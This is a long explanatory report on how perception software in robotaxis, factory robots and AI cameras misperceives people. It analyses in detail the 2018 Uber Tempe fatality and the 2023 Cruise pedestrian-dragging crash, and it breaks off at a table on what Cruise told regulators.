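# When AI Systems Misperceive People: Safety Risks on Roads, at Work, in Public Places and at Home

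## How machines perceive people, and how an error becomes an injury

Robotaxis, cars with automatic braking, robot arms, delivery robots, humanoid robots and AI cameras run software that estimates, from sensor data, where people are and what they are doing. Engineers call this software "perception". Based on its estimate, the machine brakes, steers, swings an arm or sends an alarm to someone who will act. The people harmed by a wrong estimate are often pedestrians, workers or passers-by who never agreed to be near the machine and may not have noticed it.

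The number of machines in use varies widely by type. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the company's miles there are now driven without a passenger, and on those miles everyone the car could hurt is outside it. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes a human-driven car when software predicts a collision, is far more common and is fitted to most new cars in the United States and Europe.

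Factories were running 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Sidewalk delivery robots are a much smaller business. One US operator, Serve Robotics, runs more than 2,000 of them, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (2026).

Humanoid robots are harder to count. Counterpoint Research put shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026), while TechNode reported about 19,100 for the same period (*Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and that robots serving the public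 in places such as parks and shops made up most of the latest growth (*机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Current uses often require a human to operate the robot from a distance, according to an IFR release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

AI cameras may be the hardest to count, because a school or hospital can get one by adding software to a camera it already has.

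### From sensor data to action

Most of these machines work through a similar sequence, though few makers publish the details. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published one of the fullest public descriptions of how such a system works, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car ran an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all of the driving within set limits while switched on.

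Suppose a man steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of such a car. Laser light and radio waves bounce off him, and several cameras capture his image. The software's detection step separates these signals from those of the road and buildings and registers that something is there. Its classification step assigns the object to a category. Uber's system had three named categories (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist) and a fourth, "other", for anything unknown.

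Tracking links successive detections of an object into a history, from which the system estimates the object's speed and direction. Two readings are too few to do this well. If they are taken a tenth of a second apart and each position is off by up to 10 centimetres, the estimated speed can be off by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. A longer history averages out such errors.

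Path prediction then estimates where the man will be over the next few seconds. Uber's software generated several possible trajectories for each object from its history and a "goal" that depended on its category. For example, the software generally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along the lane with the traffic. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or heading, abruptly only if a gentle change wasn't enough.

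The sequence repeats many times a second, and mistakes at each stage carry into the next. According to the NTSB account, the software assigned no goal to an object in the "other" category and treated it as standing still. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the person's observed speed that they would cross, provided that it kept detecting them and kept the category "pedestrian". Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Misclassifying an object could therefore lead the software to predict the wrong path, even if it had measured those earlier positions well.

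Every such system also has an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. The domain for Uber's system covered premapped routes at up to 45 mph, day or night, except in heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only the route, and the human operator in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

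A camera measures the brightness and colour of light arriving from each direction. It is the best of the three main sensors for identifying things, because its images show details such as the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light and the way a person is facing. It is weak at measuring distance. A single camera does not measure depth directly, so software has to infer it from size, position and context. A pair of cameras can triangulate, but the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a pair that is off by half a metre at 20 metres will be off by about 8 metres at 80. Darkness, low sun, glare from headlights and a dirty lens all degrade the image.

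Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and copes well with rain and fog, but it is poor at fine detail. If a radar can separate objects only when they are 4 degrees apart, then at 50 metres it cannot distinguish objects less than about 3.5 metres apart, so a person beside a parked car may appear to be part of the car. People also reflect radio waves much more weakly than metal does.

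Radar also has difficulty detecting pedestrians who are crossing the road. Someone walking straight across moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so their echo has nearly the same frequency shift as a lamp post's. Signs, drain covers and barriers return strong echoes, and designers often have the software discount stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for all of them. This can cause the software to discount a crossing pedestrian as well.

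Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A return from 100 metres takes about two thirds of a microsecond. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, and it gives accurate positions and three-dimensional shapes. Fog, heavy rain and snow scatter the beam, and dark clothing reflects less of it. Distant objects also produce fewer returns. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically gets about 55 returns per sweep from an adult 25 metres away, but only three or four from the same adult at 100 metres. That may be enough to detect that something is there, but it is rarely enough to identify it.

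Uber's test car carried one roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres in a narrow field of view, and eleven cameras. Combining sensors, which engineers call fusion, lets one compensate for another's weakness, but the software needs a rule for when their readings conflict. Uber's rule gave some sensors priority over others and favoured the most recent observation.

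No combination of these sensors solves occlusion, which occurs when an object hides a person from view. A parked van blocks the light that cameras and lidar need and most of the radar signal. A child behind the van does not appear in the data, and the only protection is to drive as though a child might be there.

### How a machine can get a person wrong

The simplest failure is a missed detection, in which the software does not register a person who is there. Someone in dark clothes on an unlit road may produce too weak a signal, someone lying on the ground may look unlike anything in the training data, and someone behind a van produces no signal at all.

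In a misclassification, the software detects an object in the right place but assigns it the wrong category. It might label a person pushing a loaded bicycle as a vehicle, or a wheelchair user as an unknown object. How much this matters depends on how later stages use the category. A machine that stops for anything solid in its way can tolerate more misclassifications than one that predicts movement from the category.

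The software can also locate and classify a person correctly but predict their path wrongly. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may suddenly run, or a worker walking past a robot may turn back for a dropped tool. Some of these errors come from poor tracking, and others happen because people change their minds too quickly for their past movements to show it.

Misread context is the hardest failure to find in the data afterwards, because the machine has the correct position, category and speed for every visible object. It does the wrong thing because it has missed what the scene implies. For example, a stopped school bus with its lights flashing means that children may cross, including children no sensor can yet detect. A car that misses this may pass the bus even though it has correctly identified every visible object around it.

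Some machines cannot perceive people. A conventional factory arm repeats a programmed movement inside a fence that keeps workers out, and a switch on the gate cuts the power when the gate opens. If someone is inside the fence while the power is on, the arm cannot detect them. Even a machine with a camera cannot perceive people if its software searches the image only for the parts it has to pick up. Arms built to share a space with workers need a way to sense them and a protective separation distance, which is the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop before contact.

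These failures often occur together but need different fixes. For example, a better lidar does not help a car that misreads a school bus, and a robot arm without a sensor cannot benefit from more training images.

### Missed detections against false alarms

A false alarm is a report of a person or hazard that is not there. Designers want few false alarms and few missed detections, but with any given detector they have to accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

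A detector scores each patch of an image or cluster of laser returns, say from 0 to 1, on how strongly it resembles a person. Engineers choose a threshold, and the machine treats anything that scores above it as a person. Real people mostly score higher than shadows, bags and posters, but the scores overlap. Given 100 people and 10,000 other things, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 might find 90 of the people and raise 10 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might let it find 98 people but raise 200 false alarms.

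It is tempting to say that a life is worth any number of false alarms, and a simple calculation seems to support this. Let p be the probability that the thing ahead is a person, M the cost of failing to stop for a person, and F the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If M is 99 times F, the machine should stop whenever p exceeds 0.01. But the harm from a false alarm isn't fixed, and false alarms can be frequent. A detector that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm in one image out of 10,000 means three or four every hour. A car that brakes hard that often risks being hit from behind, and its owner may switch the feature off. Guards and nurses who get that many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, including the true ones. The detector's score is also often a poor estimate of p.

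A better detector, one whose scores overlap less, improves both rates at once. Short of that, designers can improve accuracy by making the machine wait until several images in a row give the same result before it acts. The gain is smaller than it looks on paper, since a shadow that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble a person in the next. The machine also keeps moving while it waits. In an emergency, Uber's software held off braking for one second while it ran a check, and a car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres in that time. Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or for a very sudden change in braking.

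### What carries an error through to a person

Perception software makes errors constantly, but nearly all of them hurt nobody. An error can injure someone only through speed, force or a human response.

An AI camera cannot touch anyone, so its errors injure people only through what others do or fail to do in response. For example, armed police may arrive expecting a weapon after a false report, or no nurse may come after a missed fall. People can also prevent the injury, as when a guard checks the video before calling anyone.

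A robot's force matters as well as its speed. A 100-kilogram delivery robot at walking pace carries about 110 joules of energy, compared with about 180,000 for a two-tonne car at 30 mph. The robot can knock over a frail person, but it is unlikely to kill a healthy one. A factory arm can do grave harm even when it moves slowly, because its motors keep pushing after contact and can crush a person against a fixed frame. Designers can limit this harm through compliance, meaning parts that give way on contact, which works even when the software has failed to detect the person. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety combines compliance with collision avoidance based on perception.

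For cars, speed dominates, and the arithmetic is short. A car that travels at speed v and starts to brake after a delay t, with a constant deceleration a, stops in a distance

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), the braking distance is about 12.8 metres. Each half second of delay adds 6.7 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance is 22.4 metres.

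The delay has a more than proportional effect on the person in front of the car. Put a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph on the dry road:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12.8 m | stops 7.2 m short |
| 0.5 s | 19.5 m | stops 0.5 m short |
| 1.0 s | 26.2 m | 21 mph |
| 1.5 s | 32.9 m | 30 mph |

One extra second turns the near miss in the second row into the full-speed impact in the last row. The third row shows that braking late still helps, because a car at 21 mph carries about half the energy it carries at 30 mph.

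The margin shrinks quickly at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 45 mph, the maximum Uber allowed its test cars in Tempe, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 28.9 metres to stop. If its lidar detects a person 100 metres ahead, the software has about 3.5 seconds to classify the person, track them and predict their path before it is too late to stop.

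## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 running Uber's test software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and none of the car's sensors had failed. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software went wrong, but neither she nor the software braked for Herzberg before the car hit her.

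### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg had just stepped off the median and was crossing from the left. The label is the category the software gave her at that moment.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
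| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
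| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Unchanged; an alert sounds |

The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed by about 6 mph by the time it hit Herzberg, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the software predicted the wrong path

The software never predicted that Herzberg would keep walking across the road, largely because it stopped using her earlier positions whenever her label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study written for the investigation, the radar estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. Four tenths of a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object, and the software treated it as new and discarded the estimate. The software then restarted her position history each time the label switched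 between "vehicle" and "other".

The lost history does not fully explain the wrong prediction. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle". Herzberg must have moved more than a metre sideways in that time, and the software could use those positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the goal it normally gave a bicycle in a traffic lane. The assumption that came with the label seems to have outweighed the measurements. If so, keeping the history would not have been enough unless Uber also made the predicted goal depend less on the label.

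The rule that "other" objects stand still caused a different error 1.5 seconds before the crash. The software calculated that a stationary object was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it on the right, but Herzberg was walking in that direction. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so its rule of assigning no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk did not directly affect how it treated her. But because of that rule, even a correct label might not have saved her, since the software would have had to infer from her movement alone that she was crossing.

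Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road at the crash site. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to handle jaywalkers. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. Signs directed people to use it, but a decorative brick path on the median beside the crash site looked like a place to walk.

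### Why the car did not brake

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, which triggered the one-second pause in braking that Uber called "action suppression". The pause was meant to give the software time to look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

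Once the pause ended, the car was programmed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

### When the car could still have stopped

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and moving at about 20 metres per second. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², the hardest Uber allowed, would have stopped it in about 29 metres. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop.

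That still left 32 metres, so the software could have taken another 1.6 seconds to predict Herzberg's path and then stopped the car before it reached her, within all of Uber's limits.

By 1.2 seconds, judging from the recorded speeds, the car was only about 22 metres away. Here are rough estimates of its speed on reaching her if it had started to brake at that moment:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
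|---|---|
| No emergency braking (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² per second (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up by 20 m/s² per second (the build-up Uber allowed after the crash) | about 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (about the most the car could manage on that road) | close to zero |

If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the car still would not have braked hard, because it could no longer prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits. It would only have sounded the alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier. By these estimates, also removing the rule against braking to soften a collision would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more. It makes the ride smoother but is a poor limit to keep in an emergency. The estimates also assume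 that Herzberg stayed in the car's path, but a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

### The Volvo's own emergency braking

Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a system that warns the driver and then brakes automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands.

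After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the braking system handled pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when braking would have begun. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also ran a physical test, re-creating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Herzberg would probably have been safer in front of an ordinary 2017 XC90 than in front of Uber's modified one.

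### The operator

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's restricted, the operator was the last safeguard. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

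Accounts conflict over what the backup driver was looking at instead of the road. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her own phone had distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had registered no input for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later argued that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

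An attentive driver could probably have stopped. Investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the dashcam video suggests, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres. That overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

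The NTSB estimated that a driver coming out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That estimate looks cautious, because the car would then have needed only about 21 metres to stop, which would have left the driver about 2.6 seconds.

The operator's inattention was also predictable. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency, and they get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber relied on her to notice a rare failure within a couple of seconds, at night, on a road the car had handled every time before.

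Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second person's main job was to log events on a laptop, but they could also spot hazards, and their presence made it harder for the driver to watch television. Uber merged the two jobs after fitting a tablet that simplified the logging, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to log events.

Uber could have found the problem from its own recordings. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked video of the operator in this crash, who had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving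 division employed more than 1,000 people at the time but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

### Probable cause and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which contributed to the crash. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its recommendations included asking federal and state regulators to review developers' safety plans.

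Putting the operator first is debatable, because although she could have prevented the crash, Uber had built a car that depended on her attention when it was most likely to lapse. The criminal case also centred on her. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car again,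 and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

Uber also ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence for the software in general, because Uber's engineers had known this scene for six months. Uber added that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car at 45 mph has to act on more distant and less certain detections.

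### Which problems remain in current systems

Some of these faults were specific to a 2018 prototype. Uber chose to discard a person's past positions, switch off working emergency brakes and leave one operator unsupervised. Sensor limitations did not require any of these choices, and Uber reversed all three within a year. It is harder to decide what a car should do about an object it cannot classify, and how certain it must be before it brakes hard.

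Current designs can treat unknown objects very differently from how Uber's system treated those it classed as "other". Aurora (2021), which develops driverless trucks, described software that tracks moving objects and predicts their paths even when it cannot recognise them. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a separate layer of software that examines whatever the main layer cannot classify. This layer gives each object an "avoidance score" based on its size, likely material and movement, so that the truck avoids a cinder block but does not swerve for a plastic bag. Near El Paso, one truck steered around a charred trailer, which had never appeared in its training.

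However, a charred trailer is large and stationary, which makes it an easier case than a person walking with a bicycle. Aurora does not publish how often this layer misses an object or scores it wrongly. The truck might drive over a real hazard that received a low score.

Following an unfamiliar object over time also remains difficult, at least for research software. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted about 670 kinds of unusual object into real Waymo driving footage and tested whether software could keep a single identity for each one over time and across five cameras. The best combination of methods scored 25.5 out of 100. When the researchers supplied perfect outlines of every object, the score rose only to 61.6, so much of the difficulty lies in linking detections of the same object over time and across cameras. These were camera-based research methods, not the software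 in any robotaxi. They scored even lower on familiar objects such as cars and people, so unfamiliarity is not the whole problem. The inserted objects also stood still, so the results provide little evidence about unusual objects that move.

Labels still influence tracking, sometimes for good reasons. *CANMOT* (2026), a tracking method for driverless cars, uses a different estimate of measurement error for each category of object, partly because a pedestrian reflects fewer laser pulses than a car. With such a method, a wrong label could make the estimated speed less accurate but would not necessarily erase it. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes marking low-confidence detections as possibly unknown objects instead of trusting whichever label scores highest. This could suit an object whose label keeps switching, as Herzberg's did, but engineers would still have to decide how many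 false alarms to accept when they set the confidence threshold.

Uber was right that false alarms can hurt people. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, linked cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025 because it sometimes wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, which NHTSA said could happen when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox fixed this with a software update, which is a better remedy than a fixed pause because a pause also delays the response to real emergencies.

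In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi also lost track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, according to the safety engineer Philip Koopman in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The robotaxi had no operator in the driver's seat.

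## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reviews, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

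### The crash second by second

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. The woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

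| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | about 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | about 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | about 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts to brake and steer right |
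| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her; its left front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, after reaching 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled.

### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her

The robotaxi's software detected, classified and tracked the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It also tracked the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they might hit each other or where she might end up if they did.

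Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. After that, it classified her correctly only intermittently, and it finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the software had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that reacted only to a person in its path would have had to brake immediately. The software commanded braking half a second later, and the car sped up slightly in the meantime. Braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

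The Nissan's collision left much more time to react, because it happened 2.1 seconds before that deadline. Exponent estimated that people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only a very quick driver would have braked in time. Software can respond much faster, provided that it is designed to brake for a collision in the next lane.

Exponent nevertheless concluded that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline. Exponent did list the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the lane as a contributing factor. Cruise went further in its public summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her".

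In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argued that the car could have stopped in time. He also objected that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison, judging the car's reactions against a human driver's even though the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people.

Koopman also criticised the car's behaviour before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left less time to react to a surprise. Koopman thinks accelerating may also have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

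Cruise did not pay for Koopman's analysis, but he relied on the two reviews Cruise had commissioned and had no separate data from the car. Exponent's account of where the woman was just before the robotaxi ran her over seems stronger than his. Koopman wrote that she was partly on the bonnet, which comes from notes of an interview with a remote operator, while Exponent's reconstruction from the car's video has her lying face down in the lane. But Exponent's own numbers support Koopman on whether the car could have stopped.

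### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi had already stopped and would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still. It moved because of an error about her location, followed by an error in its map.

Just before the impact, the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software used the latest tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where on the car a collision had occurred. Her tracked position was wrong, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

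Cruise had programmed a different response for each kind of collision. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The software treated a side collision as less severe and had the car pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

The car was already in that lane, so even the wrong response should have left it where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the location as a place to stop.

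Misclassifying the pedestrian did not cause the dragging. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it would have chosen the same response if it had kept the label "pedestrian". A more accurate estimate of her position would have helped, as would a rule that did not depend on knowing it.

The car's systems picked up other signs that a person was trapped underneath, but the software did not recognize them as such. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated later because her body was resisting the car's movement.

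The car eventually stopped because its software treated the left rear wheel, which had not turned as far as the others, as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged the pedestrian much farther. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the cars were programmed to keep looking for a safe place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

It is unclear how much the dragging added to her injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, concluded only that the dragging "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". But Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

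### When a car should stay still after a collision

Pulling over makes sense after two cars scrape each other, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Engineers call a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash a "minimal risk condition". But if someone is under the car, moving to reach that condition can be far more dangerous than staying put. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because its stranded cars had been heavily criticised for blocking traffic.

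On a city street with a 25 mph limit, waiting usually delays other drivers only briefly, while moving could kill someone, so even a small chance that a person is underneath is a good reason to wait. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator's summary of its investigation, lists only five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, so the vehicles would rarely have had to wait after hitting a pedestrian. Waiting after hitting unidentified objects would have added some delays. A rule would also need exceptions for places where waiting is dangerous, such as railway crossings.

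Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks it should wait briefly for advice from a remote assistant. In San Francisco that would have taken seconds, since remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Notes from an internal Cruise review record one of them saying that "you could see and hear the bumps", although Quinn Emanuel could not verify this.

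Remote staff can make mistakes as well. Cruise's team initially described the crash as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, but Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. He argues that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. Safety drivers can easily miss a hazard ahead, as the Tempe crash showed, but they are much more likely to notice that the car has run someone over.

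A car following Koopman's rule without human help would need evidence that the space around and beneath it is empty. The lidars on Cruise's car could not provide this because they had almost no view of the ground just in front of the bumper. Low-mounted cameras or short-range radar could cover that area and the underside, but they would have to keep working when dirty or damaged by a collision.

Better software could also have helped without new sensors. If a car has just lost track of a person a few metres away, it can be programmed to treat the person as still there until it detects them again. It could also stop when a side camera shows legs, or when a wheel meets unexpected resistance after a collision.

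The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until the cars could better detect people around and underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided not to. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise later estimated that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had such a collision once every three and a half months to three years, and a larger fleet would have had them more often.

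Cruise submitted the recall on 2 November 2023 and said that its software update would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. The only change it described was to the collision-detection software, and it did not explain how the new software determines when the car should stay still.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineering director told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that morning. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue", but the staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and wait for questions.

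| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When Cruise provided the full video |
|---|---|---|
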